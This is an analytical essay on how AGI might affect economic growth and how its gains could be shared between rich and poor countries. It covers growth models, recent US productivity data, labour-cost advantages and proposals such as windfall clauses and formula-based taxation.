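Most claims about AGI and development, like the hope that abundance would leave states less to fight over, assume that AGI would greatly increase output. According to Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future*, the American economy has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a rate that doubles output every 35 years. Estimates of what AI could do range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to pushing annual growth above 30 percent, which would double output in under three years. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how many tasks AI would take over and how much the remaining tasks would limit growth.

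### Adding up savings task by task

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released as a working paper in 2024. It treats the economy as a set of tasks and applies Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if icing cakes accounts for 10 percent of a bakery's costs and a machine makes icing 30 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 3 percent.

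Acemoglu estimated the two inputs as follows:

- **Share of tasks.** AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the economy, and employers would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of that within ten years. This gives 4.6 percent.
- **Cost saving.** AI would save about 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

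Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

The labour saving is roughly the average from two early experiments summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). In one, professionals with access to ChatGPT completed writing tasks in 40 percent less time. In the other, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Both tested tools that helped a person with a task, whereas newer AI agents can complete many tasks themselves. The 23 percent figure is also out of date. It came from a study of computer vision, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI's computing costs are falling steeply each year, which should make many more uses profitable.

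The inputs clearly matter, but no single study settles what they should be now. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes cognitive work to be about a third of US output, which gives a rough high-end case for AI that can't do physical work.

| Share of the economy affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 percent (Acemoglu's estimate) | 14.4 percent | 0.66 percent | 0.07 points |
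| 20 percent (all the work AI could affect) | 14.4 percent | 2.9 percent | 0.3 points |
| 20 percent | 30 percent | 6 percent | 0.6 points |
| 33 percent (all cognitive work) | 50 percent | 17 percent | 1.6 points |

Only the first row is Acemoglu's. The others show that plausible changes to the inputs can raise the result tenfold or more with the same method. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did a similar exercise in 2024, questioning some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arriving at 0.7 points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but includes more occupations and assumes that AI will spread about as fast as the commercial web and cloud computing did.

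The method has limits that better inputs can't remove. Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity, including creating new tasks and making existing ones cheaper, as the blog post *contra acemoglu on ai* explains. The 0.66 percent covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out scientific discoveries, which could raise productivity even in work that AI never does. Multiplying a share by a saving is also an approximation that works best for small changes. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for the chatbots of 2023, but not a forecast for AGI, which by most definitions would do the majority of valuable work.

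### If AI replaces labour and produces ideas

As an economy gets richer, it can build more machines but can't make more people to run them, so each extra machine adds less to output. This is one reason growth doesn't keep accelerating. AI that could do any job would remove this limit, because companies could then spend their income on more AI workers as well as more machines.

Some of those artificial workers could do research. In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In their most extreme case, output grows hyperbolically, as capability did in the earlier example of self-improving AI. In practice, the growth rate would keep rising until something else ran short.

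*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models output as T × K^β, where T is the level of technology and K is the economy's total stock of machines and AI workers. If β = 1, doubling K alone doubles output, as copying every factory and office would. But doubling K also doubles the resources for research. Because ideas get harder to find, the paper uses an estimate from US data that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by only about 25 percent. Output still reaches 2.5 times its original level. Since output has grown more than K, the economy can then expand K by a larger percentage than before, so the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

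Growth can accelerate even if β is somewhat less than 1. Technology rises with K^0.32 in this example, so growth accelerates whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1. This condition is met if doubling the number of machines and AI workers raises output by a little over 60 percent at a given level of technology. The argument has some support from history. For thousands of years, higher output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. Growth stopped accelerating after birth rates fell in richer countries.

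Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. In their simplest model, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output reaches this rate if the hardware for an AI that can replace one average worker costs no more than about $15,000. They estimated that it would cost about that much, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, the hardware would cost $150,000 and growth would fall well short of 30 percent. However, they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would cut the cost sixteenfold in a decade. The calculation leaves out robots, so it applies only to work that software can do.

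Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even in a paper they wrote while at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it applies economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

AI research would probably be the first place for this feedback to appear. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. It depends on three effects:

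1. how much a 1 percent increase in research effort improves algorithms
2. how much a 1 percent improvement in AI adds to research effort
3. how much a 1 percent improvement in algorithms improves AI.

If the three percentages multiply to more than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. By their calibration, this happens when a one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9 percent since coding agents launched, and they see signs that it has been increasing. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which can be badly wrong, so it is only weak evidence that the figure is still below 15 percent.

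### Why the last tasks matter so much

A restaurant with a robot that cooks instantly still can't serve more people than its waiters can handle. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones limit output however abundant the others become. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks "weak links".

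At an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of tasks, measured by cost, that AI takes over. Let M be the amount of work done on each of those tasks and R the amount done on each of the others, with both equal to 1 at the start. Output Y is then given by

1/Y = s/M + (1 − s)/R.

If AI makes M very large, the first term vanishes and Y = R/(1 − s). If workers stay where they are, R is still 1, so output is at most 1/(1 − s) times its starting level. If all the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, R also rises to 1/(1 − s), and output is at most 1/(1 − s)² times its starting level.

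With s = 0.5, output doubles if workers stay put and quadruples if they move. With s = 0.9, it increases tenfold if they stay put and a hundredfold if they move. The table also includes an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer.

| Share of tasks automated without limit | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
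|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |

The same 90 percent automation could raise output less than threefold or as much as a hundredfold, depending on whether workers can move to other jobs. The real result would probably fall between the columns for workers who stay and workers who move, because an accountant can retrain as an electrician, but this takes time. Both columns show upper limits because they assume unlimited computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people in the American labour force.

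The growth rate depends on both the size of the increase and how long it takes. A fourfold rise over 20 years is about 7 percent growth a year. A hundredfold rise would have to happen within about 17 years to meet the threshold for explosive growth, which is 30 percent a year.

The evidence on the elasticity of substitution favours strong complements. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts it at 0.3. They argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still, because companies can also respond to cheap machines by changing which tasks they automate. For example, a computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000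 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a larger share on it as it became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people at the average pace of past decades, growth rises from about 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

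Both simulations depend on estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Jones and Tonetti got these estimates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". Past automation may also be a poor guide to AGI, because earlier machines each did one kind of task, while an AGI could learn new tasks as soon as they became bottlenecks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of the Jones scenarios discussed there. The gap is largely because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner. The two sides' models differ less than their forecasts. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines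 can do every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks could prevent it. The main question is how long the last tasks will take to automate.

### Energy, physical work, rules and slow adoption

Some of the weak links are already visible in data centre construction. Electricity may be plentiful in a country but unavailable where a company wants to build, because power lines can take longer to plan than power stations. Marciniak reports that from 2022 onwards, some housing developers in west London, where data centres had taken up much of the local grid's capacity, learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that American businesses in several regions can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices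 for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

These shortages slow growth, but they don't show where growth would stop, since high prices encourage companies to build more power lines and chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow.

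Physical work is probably a harder constraint. Jones and Tonetti mention calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A "digital-only" AGI, in Miles Brundage's phrase, could do none of these. If cognitive work is a third of output and the elasticity is 0.3, such an AGI would raise output by at most 18 percent with cognitive workers staying in their jobs, and by about 80 percent with all of them moving to physical work.

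Robots could remove this limit if they became capable enough. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a cost of about $100,000 for an industrial robot in 2015. At that price, one for each of 165 million American workers would cost $16.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of Erdil and Besiroglu's $70 trillion figure for the US capital stock. That investment would be very large but not impossible over a decade or two. It is less certain that anyone can build a robot at that price that can nurse a patient or rewire a house.

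Regulation can create weak links even where the technology works. If a hospital may use an AI diagnosis only after a doctor has approved it, the number of doctors still limits how many patients the hospital can diagnose. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that blocked AI would give up enormous wealth. They point out that Britain's bans from the 1780s to the 1840s failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. But those bans restricted foreigners' access to the technology, not its use at home. Rules about who may practise medicine or law are much easier to enforce and have lasted for generations, so regulation could well slow growth in particular services for a long time, even if it can't stop AI development worldwide.

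Slow adoption spreads the same gain over more years. If AI raised output by 50 percent, it would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth over 10 years, but only about 1 point over 40 years. Electricity took up to about 40 years to transform American factories.

People have been quick to try generative AI, but so far they have used it for only a small part of their work. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans were using it by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. But it assisted with only 1 to 5 percent of all working hours. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that workers in occupations exposed to chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, with no detectable effect on their pay or hours. Both studies came before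 the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how fast people adopt AI than of how much time it can save now.

### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

The United States has invested heavily in AI and uses it widely, so faster growth should appear there early. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour worked outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew strongly while hours didn't change, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work.

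A single quarter is weak evidence, however. Productivity growth was only 0.3 percent in the first quarter, as Quartz (2026) reported, and 2.1 percent in the second. Over the year to the third quarter it was 2.4 percent, not much more than the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The figures also change after publication. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent, but it later said that 4.9 percent was the highest since 2020, which implies that it had lowered the earlier figure.

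The longer trend is more encouraging, with productivity growing 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2019 and fell slightly in the latest year. These figures also measure output per hour, not total factor productivity, so they can rise simply because each worker has more equipment.

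Total output shows a similar pattern. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but growth slowed to 0.2 percent by the end of that year. In the third quarter of 2026, growth reached 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026).

Much of AI's recent effect on growth comes from building it rather than using it. Investment in information-processing equipment grew 37.4 percent, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, an earlier report on the same quarter. But the United States imports much of that equipment, so its net contribution to American GDP is more modest, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Economists and policymakers still describe large productivity gains from this spending as expected rather than achieved, according to Mutikani (2026) in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*.

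These data don't rule out Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, because an effect that small would not be visible in them. A routine revision in March changed the average growth rate since 2019 by 0.2 points, about three times as much. Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points would be noticeable if it lasted several years. The faster growth since 2019 is compatible with their estimate, but it is clearly not explosive.

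### How to tell which model is right

| Model | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Small savings on existing tasks | Most businesses use AI routinely, but total factor productivity grows only a few tenths of a point faster than before. |
| Weak links | Services that AI can provide become very cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, while prices and wages rise in care, construction and other work it can't do. Growth increases slowly. |
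| Explosive growth | Robots take over physical jobs, the share of income going to machines rises year after year, and so does the growth rate. |

One of these signs may already be present. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation eventually reduces that share to zero. But profits also rose sharply in the latest year, and a company can increase profits without automating, so the fall alone is not good evidence of automation.

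GDP figures may take a long time to show whether weak links will prevent explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on past automation, the growth paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for about 75 years. A more informative sign would be whether machines are taking over the jobs that have resisted them longest. Growth above 6 percent for several years around 2030 would match Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, although a recovery from a deep recession could produce similar figures for a year or two.

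Normal economic growth also wouldn't prove that AI progress was slow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy. AI research could become much faster because computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm works, while nursing and construction improved no faster than before. AGI might then bring cyberweapons and a race for superintelligence without an economic boom to help governments pay for their response.

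## How the gains could be shared between rich and poor countries

An economic boom in the countries that own AGI might not reach the rest of the world. For half a century, poor countries have caught up mainly by offering cheaper labour. AGI could remove that advantage, but it could also give these countries medical, legal and engineering knowledge that they have never been able to afford.

### How countries caught up by selling cheap labour

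Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe manufacturing for export as the one development model that has been enormously successful over this period. They recall that South Korea was once advised to keep growing rice because it did that relatively well. The South Koreans observed that nobody had ever become rich by growing rice, and built factories instead. Exporting simple goods made by low-paid workers brought in jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and the factories taught people skills that let the country move on to more complex products. India and the Philippines later did something similar with services such as call centres and office work.

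Suppose an American company pays $40,000 a year for a customer-service agent at home and would pay $12,000 for one in Manila. Moving the job saves $28,000. If AI does half the work at almost no cost, moving the rest still saves $14,000. If AI does all of it, the company has no wages left to save on and can run the software anywhere. A low-wage country's advantage therefore shrinks as AI does more of the job, but disappears only when AI does all of it.

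### A model of falling export income

Korinek and Stiglitz show how a poor country could lose from a technology that makes the world richer. In their model, world output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (including machines, software and advanced skills), L is ordinary labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A poor country that owns only labour earns (1 − α)Y/L per worker.

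Automation raises α, which increases world output but reduces labour's share of it. The increase in output helps everyone who has something to sell. A small rise in α still makes the poor country worse off if capital per worker is below e^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 when α is 0.4. The following figures use invented amounts of capital, so only the pattern matters.

| Capital per worker | Capital's share of income | World output per worker | Poor country's income per worker |
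|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 percent | 1.55 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 50 percent | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 80 percent | 2.41 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 40 percent | 2.51 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 50 percent | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 80 percent | 6.31 | 1.26 |

Even modest automation hurts the poor country when capital is scarce. If capital is plentiful, workers are the scarce input, so modest automation helps the country. Sweeping automation still cuts its income by 16 percent in that case, while world output grows two and a half times.

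Workers in rich countries lose in the same way, but their governments can tax the owners of capital and compensate them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens.

These are short-run results. Higher returns encourage people to invest, and more capital makes each worker more productive. In the example with 3 units of capital and a rise in α to 50 percent, the poor country's income first falls by 7 percent. If investors then keep adding capital until the return drops back to its original level, income ends up 30 percent higher than at the start. Korinek and Stiglitz find that labour generally gains in the long run if it is the only input that people can't accumulate.

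That reassurance doesn't hold if land or minerals are also scarce, or if machines can replace workers completely, as AGI might. A worker then can't earn more than it costs to use a machine for the same job, and the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. On this reasoning, a country that exports copper would do better under AGI than one that exports shirts. Resource exporters could lose too, since AI might help industry use less of what they sell. Korinek and Stiglitz are particularly worried about oil exporters that depend on imported food.

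### Where work and tax revenue might go

In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked about 50 of its staff, outside economists and AI experts to imagine that by the early 2030s AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports what the participants expected if governments kept their current policies. Factories would return to rich countries as robots made labour costs less important, and services would gather in places with good digital infrastructure. Investors would favour countries with reliable electricity and clear rules, so money could flow out of countries that lacked them. Rich countries would probably want fewer migrants, which would presumably reduce the money that migrants send home.

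Governments everywhere would also collect less in wage taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that the countries that host the chips and the leading AI companies will benefit because they can tax them, while other countries must rent their computing from abroad. If a call centre in Manila closed because an American data centre had taken over its work, the Philippines would lose the taxes on the workers' wages and have little power to tax the data centre.

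Even the host countries might struggle to keep the revenue. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) notes that production becomes more mobile as it depends less on human labour, so a country that taxes AI may drive production elsewhere. Some middle-income countries could still do well. Korinek and Stiglitz think China has changed its economy enough to be among the winners.

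### Cheap expertise as another way to catch up

The World Bank is optimistic about AI in developing countries because a tool that can interpret medical scans, for example, adds far more in a district with no specialists than in a city full of them. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that small, low-cost tools could bring better medical care, teaching, court services and farming advice to millions of people. The bank claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It advises them to adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to build advanced AI.

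There is some evidence that AI helps most where skill is scarce. In the study of customer-support agents that Marciniak summarises, the least experienced agents improved the most, while the best gained little speed and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. AI that helps people this way could protect jobs in poor countries as well as improve services. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, expects labour-saving technology to erode the advantage of low wages, but thinks AI could help reverse this if it adds to workers' abilities instead of replacing them.

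However, poor countries often lack more than expertise. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. People also need the skills to act on what they learn. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), another IMF study, estimated that a country in the lowest productivity group would take about 65 years on average to leave it if its people's education and skills were below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they were above it. If the chance of leaving were the same every year, about 27 percent of countries below the threshold would leave within 20 years, compared with 56 percent of those above it.

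This doesn't prove that skills cause the difference, since countries with better schools may also have better governments. The figures also come from the past, when people had to do the learning themselves. An AGI that could train staff, redesign a factory and fix its own mistakes might replace some of the missing skills. Imam and Temple expect AI to help poor countries catch up if it makes learning and adaptation easier there, but to reinforce the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms.

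Cheap expertise doesn't replace lost export income. As Korinek and Stiglitz note, health care and education for a country's own people may earn little income from abroad. A country could have much better clinics and still be unable to pay for imported fuel and medicines.

### Jobs in call centres and exposed occupations

Call centres should be among the first places to show whether AI is removing poor countries' low-wage advantage, because the work is digital and they export a lot of it. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

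But the decline began in rich countries. If companies were using AI to bring work home, poor countries should have lost jobs first. The pattern better fits the earlier example, in which AI does part of the work and companies still save money by sending the rest abroad. In the Philippines, contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association quoted in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). That growth is hard to reconcile with a collapse, although the figure includes other office services, predates the AI agents of 2026, and comes from an association with an interest in sounding confident.

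Young people's jobs may give an earlier warning, since a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. The evidence is mixed:

- In the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026).
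- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Something other than AI must explain at least part of that fall.

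AI can do more of the existing work in rich countries than in poorer ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, puts 14.2 percent of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries but only 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones. It could substantially raise productivity in 18.7 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2 percent in the others. Poorer countries therefore have about 3.6 jobs that AI could improve for every job at risk, while rich countries have 1.3. A background study with the International Labour Organisation covered 135 countries and around two-thirds of the world's workers, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026).

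Employment data so far seem to support these estimates. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT had displaced far more jobs in high-income countries than elsewhere, and that employment in developing countries had grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. But it also found that generative AI was reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially at firms with strong links to the world market. The loss of a labour-cost advantage should affect these firms first.

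The estimates are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, which could do tasks that generative AI can't. The risk in poor countries is low partly because many people there work in farming and other manual jobs, but capable robots would put those jobs at risk too. A count of exposed jobs also doesn't show how many people would lose work if foreign customers bought robots.

### Unequal use and unequal compute

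AI has spread quickly, but a much smaller share of people use it in poor countries than in rich ones. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that AI had 1.2 billion users after three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. In some rich countries about two in three people use AI tools, compared with around 5 percent in many low-income ones. Developing countries can still have most of the users because most people live there, and large middle-income countries account for many of those users.

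Earlier technologies followed a similar pattern. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a set of UNDP slides on the report, cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that separates how long a technology takes to arrive in a country from how intensively people use it once it arrives. A country can therefore receive AI early and still fall behind because few people use it. The World Bank found a similar gap among businesses, which was wider for more complex uses of AI and between small and large firms.

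Computing power is even more concentrated. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, though it evidently didn't classify China as one. According to UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025), 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 percent of the world's private investment in research and development.

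A country without its own computing cluster can still use AI by renting computing from abroad. But these payments would matter more if AI did most of the work. A Kenyan accountant spends their wages and pays tax in Kenya, but when a Kenyan company pays a foreign AI service instead, most of the money leaves the country. Competition between AI companies would limit this loss by helping to keep prices low. If one company or country had the only AGI, it could charge far more.

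### What the institutional studies assume

The most detailed numerical study is the IMF's *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). It estimates how much AI could raise a country's productivity, based on how much of the country's work AI could affect, how ready the country is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the technology. Cerutti and colleagues then used these estimates in a ten-year simulation of the world economy.

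In the more optimistic of two scenarios, AI raises world output by nearly 4 percent over the decade and American output by 5.6 percent. In the cautious scenario, the gains are 1.3 percent and 1.9 percent. Rich countries could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries, partly because 60 percent of jobs in rich countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income ones. If poorer countries had limited access to AI, its effect on growth would be more than three times as large in the United States as in those countries. Better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

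These results are less dramatic than the phrase "great divergence" suggests. Suppose a rich country is 50 times as rich as a poor one, and AI raises their incomes by 5.6 and 2.5 percent. The ratio rises to about 51.5, but both countries are better off than without AI. Korinek and Stiglitz worry about a worse outcome, in which a country's income falls. Cerutti and colleagues could easily miss such a loss, because their model leaves out unemployment and treats AI mainly as raising each country's productivity. Their model does include one threat to poorer countries' exporters, which is that productivity gains in rich countries' services could weaken those countries' currencies and make poorer countries' goods relatively more expensive.

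The UNDP report has a broader aim, which is to examine AI's effects on people, economies and governments in Asia and the Pacific. It has no comparable model and instead combines existing research with measures of income, skills and digital access. Schellekens describes a capability gap, in which richer countries can do more with AI, and a vulnerability gap, in which poorer ones are less able to help people who lose their jobs. Fewer than one in five rural residents of the region can use basic spreadsheet functions, for example. UNDP and the IMF agree that the gains will be uneven, but they disagree about their size. UNDP estimates that AI could eventually add around 2 percentage points to annual growth. Sustained for ten years, that would raise output by about 22 percent, more than five times the IMF's optimistic figure for the world.

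Newer studies mostly support the view that rich countries will gain first. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) presents a simulation in which poorer economies adopt AI later and initially face a higher cost of capital, so a temporary gap could last a long time. The Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) stresses how much emerging economies differ from one another. The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) attributes the smaller gains expected in poorer countries to their lack of knowledge-intensive services.

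| Study | Method | Does it model AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues (IMF) | Simulation of the world economy over ten years | No. It assumes modest productivity gains. |
| Imam and Temple (IMF) | Past movements of countries between productivity levels | No. It applies historical patterns to AI. |
| UNDP | Existing research and measures of readiness | No. It covers today's AI. |
| UNCTAD | Assessment of infrastructure, data and skills | No. It covers today's AI. |
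| World Bank | Job exposure, business surveys and cases from developing countries | No. It covers today's AI. |
| Barhoumi and colleagues (IMF) | Expert discussion of two scenarios | Nearly. AI can do most kinds of work, but there are no numerical results. |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Economic theory | In part. One case has machines that fully replace workers. |

The studies that give numbers therefore leave out AGI, and those that come closest to covering it make no forecasts. This gap matters for policy because most of the studies recommend improving skills and infrastructure, which is sound advice if AI remains a tool that people use. The case for training is weaker if AGI can do the jobs people are training for, and participants in the IMF workshop raised this doubt about retraining. Electricity and internet access would be useful either way.

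### Who would pay to share the gains?

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for poorer countries to share in the gains, because they can adapt a free copy to local languages. A developer may refuse to release a model's weights because it paid for the training and would give up some of the income from keeping the model private, or because criminals could use the model too. The World Bank reports that open models have made up a falling share of notable new models since 2020. As Marciniak points out, users also need chips or a cloud service to run a model, so free weights don't end dependence on foreign computing.

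Shared compute would address that problem more directly. The UN advisory body proposed a network of centres that would offer expertise, training data and computing power. It admitted that nobody could realistically promise poor countries a resource that even the richest struggle to obtain, and aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide". By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills and cooperation, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Nominating a centre requires little of a country, but sharing compute would require the countries that own most of the chips to give up computing time that their own companies want, and they might fear that a rival would gain access to it.

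Secretary-General Guterres also said in July that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Rich governments and perhaps AI companies would have to provide most of the money, and an American contribution is uncertain because the US government opposes global AI governance. The amount needed depends on the fund's purpose. A few billion dollars could pay for training and data in many countries. Paying $100 a year to each of a billion people who had lost income would cost $100 billion a year. Voters in rich countries might resist these payments most strongly if AI were also threatening their own jobs.

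*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI developers commit in advance to donating part of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. Suppose a company pledged 20 percent of its yearly profits above 1 percent of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the company would pay nothing until its profits passed $1.2 trillion, and would pay $160 billion if they reached $2 trillion. The pledge is easy to sign because few companies expect to reach the threshold.

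A windfall clause would be much harder to enforce once the money existed, because shareholders would want to keep it and the company's home government might claim it first. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The clause would also raise nothing if competition kept profits low, although poor countries would then benefit from cheaper AI.

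One advantage of taxes is that companies can't simply change their minds about paying them. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a multinational's worldwide profits among countries by a formula, so that the company can't shift them to a tax haven on paper. If an AI company made $100 billion in profit and a poor country accounted for 0.1 percent of its sales, a formula based on sales would let that country tax $100 million of the profit. At a rate of 15 percent, it would collect $15 million. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales may disadvantage developing countries, because people there have less to spend.

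AI companies would pay these taxes, but their home governments would also lose revenue if they had to share the right to tax those profits. Those governments have already defended their technology companies in similar disputes. In June 2025, the G7 countries backed an exemption for American multinationals from the main parts of a global minimum tax. A poor country could act alone by taxing its residents' purchases of AI services, but its hospitals and businesses might then pay more for the expertise they lack.

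Korinek and Stiglitz argue that sharing is in rich countries' own interest, because people in poor countries may turn against globalisation if they see it as a way for foreigners to extract money from them. Poor countries would have more bargaining power if AI companies needed their minerals or their markets. Countries whose main export is labour would gain the least bargaining power this way, and they also have the most to lose from AGI.

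## What the evidence says about the Sustainable Development Goals

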